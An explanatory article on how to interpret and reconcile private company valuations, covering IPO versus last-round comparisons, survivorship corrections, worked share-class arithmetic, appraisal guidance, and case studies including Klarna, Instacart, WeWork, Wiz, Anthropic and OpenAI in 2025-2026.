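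Studies also differ in which private price they use. Some take the price from the last funding round and others the highest price from any round. The highest price is chosen with hindsight, so it will tend to look too high even if every round was fairly priced at the time.

### How often companies list below their last round

The studies below cover different kinds of companies and make different comparisons, so the table shows only a rough pattern.

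| Period | Listings | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | 41 IPOs | Share price, last round | 29% lower than the round; median change +36% |
| 2024 | 18 US biotech IPOs | Valuation, last round | 11 higher |
| First three quarters of 2025 | 6 US biotech IPOs | Valuation, last round | 1 higher |
| 2025 | 17 US unicorn IPOs | Valuation, earlier private rounds | 14 lower |
| 2025 | US venture-backed listings | Valuation, last round | Median 0.97 times the round |
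| First quarter of 2026 | US venture-backed listings | Valuation, last round | Median 1.1 times the round |

The first row comes from Mondaq's *The Effect of Companies' Late Stage Venture Financings on Their IPOs* and is the only one based on share prices. Its average change was +94%, far above the median, because a few companies did extremely well. The biotech figures are from BioCentury's *IPO step-ups becoming rare* (2025). Over the whole period, BioCentury counts 11 of the 24 listings as flat or lower, one fewer than its yearly figures imply. Five of those 11 had already taken a flat or down round in their last private financing.

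The gap varies widely between companies. Stanford, Zheng and Hu compare 11 IPOs from 2025 with each company's private peak. The median company listed 16% below its peak. The bank-like app Chime listed 63.4% below, the travel software firm Navan 40.7% below, and the aircraft maker BETA Technologies 64.9% above.

Many of those peaks dated from the boom of 2020 and 2021. Fortune's *Startup down rounds are at a ten year high* (2025) likewise reports that almost every major IPO in the second quarter of 2025 valued the company below its peak. The share of companies that list below an earlier round probably depends more on how high prices were when they raised money than on any fixed bias in private prices.

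The 2025 figures also use offer prices, which leave out that year's large first-day gains. PitchBook puts the median first-day gain for unicorns worldwide at 32.2% in 2025 and 16.3% in the first half of 2026, after three years at or below 5%. A company that listed at 0.97 times its last round and rose by 32.2% would have closed its first day 28% above that round. Many such gains didn't last. The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* found that only three of the ten most notable listings since 2025 were still above their IPO price.

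The improvement in early 2026 is partly explained by which companies chose to list. According to Stanford, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Q1 2026 US VC Valuations and Returns Report*, they were mostly profitable or in sectors that government policy favored. The equipment rental firm EquipmentShare listed at $5.4 billion, up from $3.8 billion in late 2023. The crypto firm BitGo listed at $1.9 billion after a private round at $2.1 billion. By May, both traded below their IPO prices. The largest listing, SpaceX, came in June at roughly 30% above its final private mark.

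Acquisition prices are harder to compare with private valuations because buyers and sellers often keep them secret, as they did in 86.8% of American startup acquisitions in the first quarter of 2026. The published median price was 1.2 times the last round's valuation in 2025, compared with 2 times in 2021. The undisclosed deals are probably the worse ones, so these medians are likely too high.

A known sale price still has to be divided among the share classes. If the example company sold for $1.5 billion, 70% below its headline valuation, Series E holders would lose nothing, but common holders would get about a third of what their shares were worth at the time of the round.

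### The companies that never get a later price

An average of observed prices leaves out companies that have no observed price, which tend to be the worse ones. In a group of 100 companies identical to the example company, all the Series E investors paid $50 a share. If outcomes occur exactly as often as the example's probabilities imply, 25 companies list at $120 a share, 40 are sold and pay Series E holders $50 a share, and 35 fail and pay nothing.

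| Companies included | Average later price | Compared with $50 |
|---|---|---|
| IPOs only | $120.00 | +140% |
| IPOs and acquisitions | $76.92 | +54% |
| All 100 | $50.00 | 0% |

The $50 price was exactly right, yet a study of IPOs alone would conclude that private investors had found a spectacular bargain.

Funding rounds have the same problem. PitchBook counts 245 unicorns that have fallen below $1 billion since 2016, with a median drop of 67% from their peak. It records such a fall only when a company raises money at the lower price, so a company that doesn't raise money keeps its old valuation in the data. By mid-2026, 47.6% of the world's 1,743 unicorns had gone more than two years without raising any. Unicorns had six down rounds in the first half of 2026, against 31 in all of 2025, and PitchBook partly attributes the low number to companies avoiding new rounds. In the annual report,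 Stanford, Zheng and Hu estimate that more than a quarter of the 857 American unicorns were worth less than $1 billion at the end of 2025.

Sellers of private shares often quote returns only for companies that did well. Forge Global's *Late-stage private companies* reports that unicorns that went public between 2019 and 2025 had gained a median of 65.7% a year between reaching a $1 billion valuation and their IPO. Investors could not have earned that return by buying every company that reached $1 billion, because the figure excludes companies that did not list. They also had no way to know in advance which ones would.

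### Correcting for the missing prices

Researchers can correct for companies with no new price if they can estimate how likely a company is to get one. Suppose 100 companies sell shares at $50. Two years later, half are worth $100 a share and half are worth $25, an average of $62.50. Companies that doubled have an 80% chance of raising money again, and companies that halved have a 20% chance. We then see 40 prices of $100 and 10 prices of $25, which average $85. The 50 companies that didn't raise money are worth $40 a share on average.

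Dividing the number of companies in each group by that group's chance of being seen corrects the bias. The 40 winners represent 50 companies (40 ÷ 0.8), and the 10 losers also represent 50 (10 ÷ 0.2), so the average is again $62.50.

Researchers don't know those chances, so they have to estimate them along with the returns. The best-known attempt is Cochrane's *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (2005). Cochrane assumed that a company's value moves at random around a trend linked to the stock market, and that its chance of a new financing or an exit rises smoothly with its value. A company whose value falls low enough goes out of business. Cochrane then looked for the growth rate and volatility that best explained both the returns in the data and the number of companies that failed or had no further financing or exit on record.

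The correction cut the average return from 698% to 59%, and the average log return, which gives much less weight to huge successes, from 108% to 15%. The gap between the two corrected averages suggests that the 59% still depends heavily on a few huge successes.

Korteweg and Sorensen (2010), in *Risk and Return Characteristics of Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurial Companies*, model each company's value as changing every month but observed only at a funding round or an exit. The chance of observing it can depend on how much the value has changed since the last round and how long ago that round was. A long gap between prices therefore lowers the estimated value. After adjusting for market risk, the corrected returns were much lower than in earlier studies, and the estimated risk was higher.

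Both corrections are only as accurate as their assumptions about which companies raise money. In the example above, suppose the true chances of raising money were 60% for the winners and 40% for the losers. The observed average would be $70. A researcher who still used 80% and 20% would correct it to about $45, which is further from the true $62.50 than the uncorrected figure. The assumption that weak companies don't raise money can also be wrong. Stripe raised billions in 2023 after its valuation had nearly halved, while some strong companies have so much cash that they don't need another round.

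Maréchal, Mermoud and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*, used Cochrane's approach to calculate returns for funding rounds between 2010 and 2022. They used machine learning to estimate the many missing valuations. Expected returns ranged from 9.7% a year for privacy companies to 177% for blockchain companies. The boom years in the sample probably explain much of this range.

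Ouyang, Yu and Jagannathan (2020), in *Return to Venture Capital in the Aggregate*, avoided using most later-round valuations, which were missing for 76.3% of the rounds in their data. They pooled 17,242 startups that first raised money between 1980 and 2006 and followed them until 2018. For each startup, they needed only the valuation at the first round, the amounts raised afterwards and the value at exit. They usually had to estimate the first-round valuation. They counted companies that went bankrupt or never exited as worth nothing.

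The startups as a group returned 22% a year, compared with 7% for listed shares in the same industries over matching periods. Without the best 5% of startups, the return was negative after adjusting for risk. These figures cover founders and investors together, so they can't show whether late-stage investors paid too much. The return may be overstated because it ignores shares and options given to employees.

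Investors in venture funds have done less well. According to Korteweg, most studies find that since about 2000 the average fund has earned no more after fees than listed shares of similar risk, and sometimes less. Researchers have not settled whether fees explain the whole difference or whether the data and methods account for part of it.

### Four companies

**Klarna**, the Swedish payments company, raised money at a valuation of $45.6 billion in June 2021. In July 2022 it raised $800 million at a valuation of $6.7 billion, including the new money. The valuation fell by 85%, but the price per share fell by about 87% because the existing shares were worth only $5.9 billion. Klarna listed in September 2025 at $40 a share, which valued it at about $15 billion.

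Klarna's IPO valuation was 67% below its 2021 peak and about 125% above its valuation in the last big private round, in 2022. Its private shares would count as overpriced in a study that used peak valuations and underpriced in one that used the 2022 round. Both results could be right, because the 2021 investors bought in a boom and the 2022 investors bought in a slump. Investors did pay the 2022 price, though, and anyone who had to sell that summer would have been unlikely to get the 2021 price.

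**Instacart**, the American grocery delivery company, sold shares at $125 in March 2021, in a round that valued it at $39 billion. It went public in September 2023 at $30 a share, 76% lower, which valued it at about $10 billion. The Nasdaq index was at about the same level on both dates, so a general market decline doesn't explain the drop. Demand for grocery delivery was unusually high during the pandemic, and investors in 2021 seem to have expected too much of it to last.

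The investors in that round paid $265 million for less than 1% of the company, so the $39 billion valuation was based on a small purchase. Instacart began cutting its own valuation well before the IPO, lowering it to about $24 billion in March 2022. An outsider who followed those cuts would have been less surprised by the IPO than one who kept quoting $39 billion.

**WeWork**, which rents out office space, reached a headline valuation of $47 billion in January 2019, when SoftBank, its largest outside investor, invested more. In August it published an IPO prospectus showing that its 2018 loss was about as large as its revenue. Within weeks it was considering a valuation less than half as high, and it withdrew the IPO at the end of September. SoftBank rescued the company in October at a valuation of about $8 billion.

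WeWork sold no shares in its failed IPO, so it doesn't appear in a table of 2019 IPO prices. It went public in 2021 by merging with a listed shell company, at a valuation of about $9 billion including debt. A study that compared this valuation with the rescue price could show a small success, even though WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023. The $47 billion valuation was also weaker evidence than a price from a new investor, because it came from an investor that already owned a large stake and had a reason to support its value.

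The private price of **Wiz**, a cloud security company, proved too low. Its last big round, in May 2024, valued it at $12 billion. Two months later it turned down a reported $23 billion offer from Google, and in March 2025 it agreed to sell to Google for $32 billion. The sale closed in early 2026 at 2.7 times the May 2024 valuation. At that price liquidation preferences make no difference, because all preferred holders do better by converting to common stock.

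An acquirer buys control and may expect the company to make its other products more valuable, so Google could pay more per share than an investor buying 5% of Wiz. The $12 billion valuation may have been reasonable for a small stake even though the whole company sold for much more.

### How much later news can explain

An IPO price reflects what investors have learned since the private round, which may have taken place years earlier. *Pre and Post*, a study by the venture firm MVP, reports that the average time from a Series D round to the IPO was 4.6 years for companies that listed between 2011 and 2019, and 5.4 years for those that listed in 2020 and 2021. For Series H rounds, the average rose from 0.8 to 2.1 years between the same two periods.

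Gornall and Strebulaev assumed a yearly volatility of 90%. At that volatility, even if every private price had been right, about a third of companies would be worth either more than three times the median or less than a third of it after 18 months.

High volatility also pulls the median down. With a milder volatility of 60%, the median company would be worth about 30% less than the average company after two years. If private prices were exactly right and every company eventually got a price, we would therefore expect the median company to be priced well below its last round. So the 2025 median of 0.97 doesn't prove overpricing, and because it leaves out companies that failed or stayed private, it doesn't prove fair pricing either.

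With the same 60% volatility and a two-year wait, it would take about 40 companies to distinguish a 30% overpricing from chance, so the 17 unicorns of 2025 are too few. Even 40 may not be enough, because a rise or fall in the market affects all of them at once.

Prices set close together in time give a much better test. At 90% volatility, a company's value would usually change by less than 45% in two months. Google's reported first offer for Wiz was 92% above the price in a funding round two months earlier, so news about the company probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The value of control to Google may explain much of the rest.

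## How to combine conflicting prices into one estimate

Most private companies have no IPO or acquisition price to settle what they are worth, so an outsider has to work from prices that disagree. The example company is now a year past its Series E round and has not raised money since. Listed companies in the same business have fallen by 30%. An outsider could find these prices:

- the Series E round, at $50 a share
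- sales of common shares, now at $26
- an SPV that offers common shares at $27.30, including a 5% entry fee
- marks on Series E shares by five mutual funds, three at $50, one at $44 and one at $38
- a trading platform's modelled price of $34.40

These prices give company values from $2.6 billion to $5.0 billion when multiplied by the company's 100 million shares and options. To reconcile them, an analyst can first date each price, identify the share class and its terms, and take out fees. The analyst then converts each price into a company value, updates that value for listed peers and the company's results, weights the estimates by size and independence, and reports a range.

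### Dates, share classes and fees

A secondary price should be dated from when the parties agreed on it, not when the sale closed. The AICPA's *Valuation of Portfolio Company Investments of Venture Capital and Private Equity Funds* (2018), a draft guide from the professional body for American accountants, mentions a gap of 30 to 60 days in many secondary sales. If buyers had agreed on $26 a share when listed peers stood 10% higher than today, the implied company value would need to be divided by 1.1 to account for the market's fall.

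A fund mark is only as recent as the evidence behind it. Three of the five funds have not changed their mark since the round, so their $50 is based on year-old evidence even if the filing is recent.

The share class comes next. The $50 and the fund marks are for Series E shares, and the $26 is for common shares.

Without the 5% fee, the SPV's $27.30 is $26. If the SPV bought its shares in sales already on the list, its offer repeats the same evidence. The platform's $34.40 is a weighted average of the old round (35%) and the recent sales (65%). Both are already on the list, so the average can be dropped.

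### Converting to a company value

The conversion uses the round's odds and keeps the listing eight times as large as the middling sale, as before. One thing has changed. The sale is now small enough that earlier preferred holders would rather take their $10 a share than convert, so $0.8 billion comes off before the 60 million common shares and options get anything. With Y as the sale price in billions of dollars,

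common share = 25% × 80Y + 40% × (Y − 0.8) ÷ 0.06 = 26.67Y − 5.33

At $26 a share, Y is 1.175 and the company is worth 2.4Y, or $2.82 billion. A news report would more likely multiply $26 by 100 million shares, get $2.6 billion and call it a 48% discount to the headline valuation. In the model, the company has lost 22% of its value since the round, when it was worth $3.6 billion.

In the same model, a Series E share is worth 20Y + 20, so the $44 mark implies a company value of $2.88 billion and the $38 mark implies $2.16 billion. A 10% error in a Series E mark of about $41 changes the implied company value by nearly 20%, compared with about 8% for a 10% error in the common price.

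### Updating for peers and results

Only the round's price came from a full negotiation, but it needs adjusting for the year since. Lowering the values of both good exits by 30% puts the listing at $8.4 billion and the sale at $1.05 billion. In that sale, Series E holders receive $500 million, earlier preferred holders receive $300 million, and common holders share the remaining $250 million, or $4.17 per share.

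| | At the round | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series E share | $50.00 | $41.00 | −18% |
| Earlier preferred share | $34.44 | $25.00 | −27% |
| Common share or option | $34.44 | $22.67 | −34% |
| Whole company | $3.6bn | $2.52bn | −30% |

As with fund marks, the 30% has to come off the company's value, not each share price. Cutting the $50 directly to $35 would undervalue Series E.

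This update assumes the company has done about as well as its investors expected. If its results are known, an analyst can use revenue multiples instead, but mixing the two methods counts growth twice. Suppose the peers' revenue grew by 15% while their share prices fell by 30%. Their price per dollar of revenue then fell by 39%. If the example company's revenue also grew by 15%, its value fell by 30%, as before. If its revenue grew by 40%, the same drop in the multiple implies that its value fell by only 15%, to about $3.1 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because the Series E investors already paid for some of the growth they expected. The AICPA draft also says that analysts should apply a multiple of past revenue only to past revenue, and a multiple of forecast revenue only to forecast revenue.

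### Weights and a range

| Price | Where the information comes from | Company value now |
|---|---|---|
| Series E round, $50 | New investors, a year ago | $2.52bn |
| Three fund marks at $50 | The same round | $2.52bn |
| Fund mark at $44 | Manager's estimate, last quarter | $2.88bn |
| Fund mark at $38 | Manager's estimate, last quarter | $2.16bn |
| Common sales at $26 | Buyers and sellers, this month | $2.82bn |
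| SPV offer at $27.30 | The same sales | $2.82bn |

The three old marks add no information beyond the round's price. The two newer ones average $41, the same as the model's updated figure. This agreement is mildly reassuring, since the managers may have seen the company's accounts, but they also started from the round's price and adjusted it for peers.

That leaves two main estimates, $2.52 billion and $2.82 billion. A standard way to weight independent estimates is by the inverse square of the error one expects in each:

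weight = 1 ÷ (expected error)²

If the updated round might be off by 25% and the common sales by 15%, the sales get 74% of the weight and the combined estimate is $2.74 billion. Swapping the two error figures gives $2.60 billion. Nobody knows these errors precisely, so a range of roughly $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion is fairer than either number. The $5.0 billion headline valuation is 80% to 100% above that range.

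Several large sales between unrelated parties should be given a smaller expected error than one employee's sale of a few thousand shares. Averaging estimates also helps less when their errors are correlated. If two equally good estimates are each typically off by 20%, their average is typically off by 14% if the errors are unrelated, 17% if the correlation between them is 0.5, and still 20% if one estimate is a copy of the other.

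### How far the range moves

The range of $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion shows how far two methods disagree under one set of assumptions. Changing the assumptions widens it.

| Assumption changed | Updated round | Common sales at $26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.52bn | $2.82bn |
| Peers fell 20%, not 30% | $2.88bn | $2.82bn |
| Peers fell 40%, not 30% | $2.16bn | $2.82bn |
| Middling sale was $3bn at the round, not $1.5bn | $2.94bn | $2.74bn |
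| Odds of a listing have dropped from 25% to 20%, and failure is likelier | $2.10bn | $2.76bn |
| The right common price is 10% below or above $26 | $2.52bn | $2.59bn or $3.05bn |

The estimate from the updated round depends heavily on the peer group and the odds, while the estimate from common sales barely changes with either. The weakness of the estimate from common sales is that a hurried seller or an optimistic buyer may have pushed the price away from what most holders could get. A cautious reader might therefore widen the range to $2.1 billion to $3.1 billion. Common shares would have to trade at almost $49 for the company to be worth the headline $5.0 billion on the original odds.

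### Choosing peers

The 30% fall depends on which listed companies were chosen for comparison. The AICPA draft suggests comparing companies by industry, customers, size, growth, profitability and stage of development. It recommends keeping the same group from one valuation to the next unless a company's business changes or it is acquired, which reduces the temptation to pick peers that give a convenient answer. It also notes that there may be only one or two close matches, and that an early-stage company may have none.

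Suppose the example company has six plausible peers, whose shares have fallen by 14%, 19%, 27%, 33%, 41% and 46%. The average fall is 30%. An analyst who considers only the first three comparable gets 20%, and one who chooses the last three gets 40%. These averages give Series E values of $44 and $38, the same as the two newer fund marks. Both managers could defend their choice, but the resulting company values differ by $720 million.

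Software can make the choice of comparable companies less subjective. *What Makes a Peer?* (Frank, Saha and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no generally accepted definition of a comparable private company. The researchers, who work at the asset manager BlackRock, trained a program on about 53,000 companies whose headline valuations were known or could be calculated. The program predicts valuations using many decision trees, which split companies into groups by features such as country, type of deal and revenue. It treats two companies as similar if they often end up in the same final group, and gives more weight to trees that improved the predictions more.

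Peers chosen this way predicted valuations better than peers chosen by similar business descriptions or by standard measures of distance between companies' features, at least in the industries tested. The underlying program explained 46% of the variation in valuations (on a logarithmic scale) among companies it had not seen, against 36% for a simple regression. Its errors were still very large, typically a factor of about four, and about eight for the most valuable tenth of companies. The ranges meant to contain 60% of valuations were on average 1.6 times as wide as the average prediction.

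Part of the trouble is the data. Revenue was missing for 78% of the companies, and the type of deal and the country influenced the predictions far more than revenue did. The program also learned from headline valuations, so its estimates repeat their errors. But Frank and colleagues attempted a harder task than updating the price from an old round, which requires only the change in peers' prices since that round. A private company's value can rise and fall with that of its listed peers even if it is worth twice as much per dollar of revenue. Their results are a good reason not to value a company from peers alone when it has a usable price of its own.

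### How appraisers weigh secondary sales

Appraisers who value common shares for employee options have to combine the same kinds of prices. The AICPA's guide for them dates from 2013. According to Deloitte's *AICPA Releases Working Draft of Updates to Guide on Valuation* (2026), a full draft revision appeared in December 2025, with comments due by June 2026. It is not binding.

Deloitte's *Consideration of Draft Updates to the AICPA Guide on Valuing Equity Securities* (2025) describes the new approach, in which the appraiser first adjusts a sale's price for differences in share class and date and for anything else the deal included, then decides how much weight to give it. Sales deserve more weight when their prices are consistent. An appraiser should not give a sale of 1% of the shares a weight of 1%, because even a listed company's price is set by the small part of its shares that trades.

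The AICPA's drafts treat poorly informed buyers slightly differently. The 2018 draft for funds says that sales may be less relevant if the buyers lack the company's financial information. The newer draft on employee shares says that limited information may be normal for the market, in which case it is no reason to give the sales less weight. The newer view suits fair value, since the usual buyers lack that information too. Readers who want to know what the shares will eventually pay out have more reason to follow the older one.

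It can be just as hard to tell how much of a sale price is really pay for staff. In an example Deloitte takes from the draft, new investors must buy employees' common shares at the preferred price of $15, although an appraisal and other recent sales put them at about $5. The extra $10 counts as pay. If other common shares had been selling near $15, the company might instead accept $15 as a real price. The reasoning is partly circular, because an appraiser needs the fair value to identify the pay and may need the sale to estimate the fair value.

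Practice still varies. EY's *AICPA issues draft updates to its accounting and valuation guide* (2024) expects the new advice to give secondary sales more weight. PwC describes a case in which shares sell at $15 while an appraiser's model gives $3, and doubts that the model deserves any meaningful weight without a good explanation. Weighting the two equally gives $9, which neither the sales nor the model supports. For the example company, the sales give $26 and the model $22.67, so the choice of weights changes the estimate by at most $3.33. Weights matter most when the gap is large, and then it is better to find out why the prices differ. A company planning an IPO has a practical reason to do this, since the SEC may ask it to explain how it weighted such sales.

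Appraisers also differ over which model to use to divide a company's value among its shares. Equity Methods' *What's New in the AICPA "Cheap Stock" Guide* describes the usual option-style model as right for most companies, but reports that some auditors now push for a hybrid when a listing is near. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of listing at $30 a share, and that if the listing failed, its preferred shares would be worth $25 and its common shares $10. The hybrid values the preferred at $29 and the common at $26. Buyers may then reasonably pay almost the same for both classes, and a converter that assumes a distant exit would overstate the company's value.

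### Signs that a quoted valuation is unreliable

- The quote has no date, or it repeats a round from before a large move in listed peers.
- It does not name the share class, or it multiplies a common share's price by all the shares.
- The price is a bid, an asking price or a platform's estimate, and no sale took place at it.
- The price comes from an SPV and may include fees or a hidden markup.
- The only buyer already owned a large stake, or signed a commercial deal with the company at the same time.
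- The round sold a very small part of the company, or gave its investors an IPO ratchet or more than their money back.
- Several sources agree, but all of them trace back to the same round or sale.
- Whoever quotes the valuation earns a fee if the reader buys.

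## OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic sold shares at a headline valuation of $380 billion in February 2026. In April, Google agreed to invest at a valuation of $350 billion, while the platforms Hiive and Forge quoted $851 billion and about $1 trillion, respectively. Anthropic listed in November at about $1.5 trillion. The procedure used for the example company can make these figures comparable.

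### Anthropic's rounds, per share

Forge Global's *Anthropic IPO* lists the price per share of each round, but those prices can't be compared directly with the $83 IPO price. Anthropic split its shares ten for one on September 17, 2026, according to a notice on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). A share bought for $589.01 in May became ten shares that had cost $58.90 each.

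| Date | Sale | Headline valuation | Price per share after the split | Shares implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Series E | $61.5bn | $5.61 | 11.0bn |
| September 2025 | Series F | $183bn | $14.10 | 13.0bn |
| February 2026 | Series G | $380bn | $25.91 | 14.7bn |
| May 2026 | Series H | $965bn | $58.90 | 16.4bn |
| November 2026 | IPO | about $1.5tn | $83.00 | 18.1bn |

Between March 2025 and the IPO, the headline valuation rose 24-fold and the share price 15-fold. The share price rose less because of dilution, as the number of shares and options grew by about 65%. From May to November, the headline valuation rose 55% and the share price 41%.

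EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) multiplied the company's June share price by 16.94 billion shares, a count that includes potential shares such as options. The June price works out at $58.90, the same as investors had paid in May, so the extra $33 billion over the May valuation came entirely from counting more shares.

Anthropic also arranged a tender offer for employees at a valuation of about $350 billion. The employees most likely sold at or near the price of the February round, about $26 in today's shares. The tender's valuation is 8% below the round's $380 billion, probably because it leaves out the $30 billion of new cash the round raised. Google's investment in April was also at a $350 billion valuation, so it probably repeated February's price too.

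### The April quotes

The Hiive and Forge valuations are harder to convert to share prices because each depends on the share count the platform used. On the February count, Hiive's $851 billion works out to $58 a share and Forge's $1 trillion to $68. But Hiive's April figure seems to be based on only about a billion pre-split shares. That is fewer than in March 2025, so the count was probably out of date or left out some options.

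| April 2026 | Valuation | Per share, on February's count | Per share, on a billion old shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiive | $851bn | $58 | $85 |
| Forge | about $1tn | $68 | $100 |

Under the first interpretation, Hiive's price was within 2% of what professional investors paid in May. Under the second, buyers were offering 44% more than those investors had paid, which was roughly what IPO buyers paid in November. A reader who saw only "$851 billion" could not tell which interpretation was correct.

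On either reading, the platforms' users were right that February's price was badly out of date, as later revenue figures show. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $4.8 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

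| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Valuation set in or soon after that quarter | Valuation ÷ yearly revenue at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | about $4.8bn | $380bn (February) | 20 |
| Second | about $11.6bn | $965bn (May) | 21 |
| Third | $16.8bn | about $1.5tn (November) | 22 |

Anthropic's valuation rose mostly because its revenue grew. The multiple of revenue that investors paid barely changed all year. These multiples are rough, because each sale took place partway through a quarter or after it, and the February investors had seen less revenue than the quarter eventually brought in.

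An outsider can use the same arithmetic to update the February price. Revenue in the second quarter was 2.4 times that of the first, and multiplying $25.91 by 2.4 gives about $62 a share, close to the May price of $58.90. This method normally overshoots, as it did for the example company, but it came close here because growth seems to have far exceeded what the February investors expected.

Buyers in April could not have known Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, because the quarter had only begun. The company's accounts became public months later, with its IPO filing. The quotes, like the futures on Anthropic, may have mostly followed press reports of investors' offers. Buyers also could not have foreseen the company's May warning about unapproved transfers.

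If the share price had climbed at a steady daily percentage rate from $25.91 on February 12 to $58.90 on May 28, it would have been about $41 in mid-April. By that estimate, Google's price was about 37% too low, and Hiive's, using the February share count, was 40% too high. The real path was surely less smooth, but the average of the old price and the Hiive quote, about $42, would have been a better estimate than either.

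### Why the company's own prices lagged

After its February priced round, Anthropic did not hold another for three and a half months, and its quarterly revenue more than doubled in that time. A two-month-old price would be a minor problem at most companies, but at Anthropic it understated the company's value by more than a third.

Keeping the tender price low, at the last round's price, also avoided arguments over the accounting for employee pay and the next 409A appraisal. The employees who sold at about $26 gave up a lot, though they could not have known how much.

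Google's April price of $350 billion was part of a wider relationship, since Google already owned a large stake in Anthropic and sold it computing capacity. The two companies may also have agreed on the price well before they announced it. An investor who brings computing capacity and a promise of later money can reasonably ask for a lower share price. The $350 billion is therefore not a reliable measure of what Google thought Anthropic was worth in April.

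### What the $965 billion included

New investors in the May round got fairly ordinary terms. Forge lists a preference equal to the money invested, no participation, and the same rank for every round. Suppose the buyers saw a 10% chance that another company would buy Anthropic for a fifth of $965 billion, and expected all preferred shares to convert otherwise. Ignoring interest, the company would have been worth 90% of $965 billion plus 10% of $193 billion, or about $888 billion. The headline valuation would then have been about 9% too high, just below the 10% to 30% suggested earlier for companies that raised money on good terms.

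The round itself had three prices.

| Part of the May round | Price per share before the split | Shares | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series H-1 and H-2 | $589.01 | 101.0m | $59.5bn |
| Series H-4 | $50.48 | 70.7m | $3.6bn |
| Series H-3 | $20.93 | 92.8m | $1.9bn |

The low prices were set earlier. Forge lists $50.48 for shares that Amazon bought in November 2024, and $20.93 for shares issued in March 2025. Some investors had probably lent money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, or made other commitments that fixed the price early. They paid $5.5 billion for shares worth $96 billion at the new price.

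Across all three parts, investors paid an average of $246 a share, which would value the company at only about $400 billion. This average is a worse guide than the headline valuation because the low prices date from when the company was much smaller. An average is the better guide when a startup sells shares at two prices within days, so an analyst has to find out when the parties agreed on each price before averaging.

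The notes also distorted Anthropic's accounts. As the shares rose, the company had to revalue what it owed the noteholders, which Mowshowitz says caused a loss of about $80 billion. The loss did not come from spending, and Mowshowitz reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year.

### The IPO and the first two weeks

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. The company then sold 1.10 billion new shares at $83, existing holders sold another 24 million, and seven companies bought 313 million non-voting shares at the same price (Anthropic, 2026).

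The cover of the filing gave no valuation, so reporters calculated their own. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, found figures from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion on the day the range came out, all consistent with the filing. At the final price of $83, the choice of share count makes this difference:

| Shares counted | Number | Valuation at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares outstanding after the IPO | about 13.4bn | about $1.1tn |
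| Plus options and stock awards already granted | about 16.2bn | about $1.3tn |
| All potential shares | about 18bn | about $1.5tn |

The number of outstanding shares comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), plus the extra shares from the enlarged offering. The options and awards come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The $1.5 trillion valuation in most headlines uses the largest share count, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), which cites Axios. The $965 billion valuation from May also includes potential shares, so comparing it with $1.1 trillion, which excludes them, would hide most of the gain.

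Once trading began, the share price moved by more in two weeks than many companies' prices do in a year.

| Date in 2026 | Price | Compared with May's $58.90 |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, IPO offer | $83.00 | +41% |
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 | +89% |
| November 19, close | about $97 | +65% |
| November 20, close | $88.91 | +51% |
| Following week, low | $73.85 | +25% |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | +81% |
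| December 3, high | $123.18 | +109% |

The opening price comes from Harmantas (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% in Nasdaq debut after record IPO*; the low and the November 30 close come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026); and the high comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The May price was too low in every row. Whether the April quotes were too high or too low depends on the day. If Hiive's buyers were really offering $85 a share, that price was 15% too high at the November low and far too low a week later.

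The share count problem appears again in reports of Anthropic's market value on December 3. The newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gave $1.57 trillion with the share at $118.86. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gave almost $2.2 trillion at $121.50, counting all potential shares. The second valuation is about 40% higher than the first, though the share price is only 2% higher.

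Only about 8% of Anthropic's outstanding shares were sold in the IPO, so a modest amount of buying can move the price. Anthropic may join the Nasdaq 100 index on December 11, and ABC Bourse cites a JPMorgan estimate that funds tracking such indexes would then buy $12.7 billion of the stock. At $120 a share, that is about 9% of the shares sold to the public. Other holders will be able to sell later, and Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, names insider sales and the end of lock-ups as possible tests of the price. The price after the lock-up, which best reflects what private investors can actually get, is not yet available.

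### OpenAI

OpenAI reached a headline valuation of $852 billion in March 2026 after raising $122 billion, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026). Its valuation before the new money was $730 billion. Secondary prices that spring implied about $880 billion, only 3% above the headline figure, and reports described five sellers for each buyer.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
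| March | Funding round, $122bn | $852bn |
| Spring | Secondary price | about $880bn |
| August | Purchase of employees' shares, almost $7bn | $852bn |
| November | Funding round, $11bn | $1.25tn |

*OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI bought almost $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, without outside investors, at its March valuation. Employees had no competing bidders, and the company had no reason to offer more. Three months later, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) put the company's valuation in a new round 47% higher. The price per share probably rose by less, because OpenAI will have issued more shares since the buyback. If the number of shares grew by 5%, the price per share rose by 40%.

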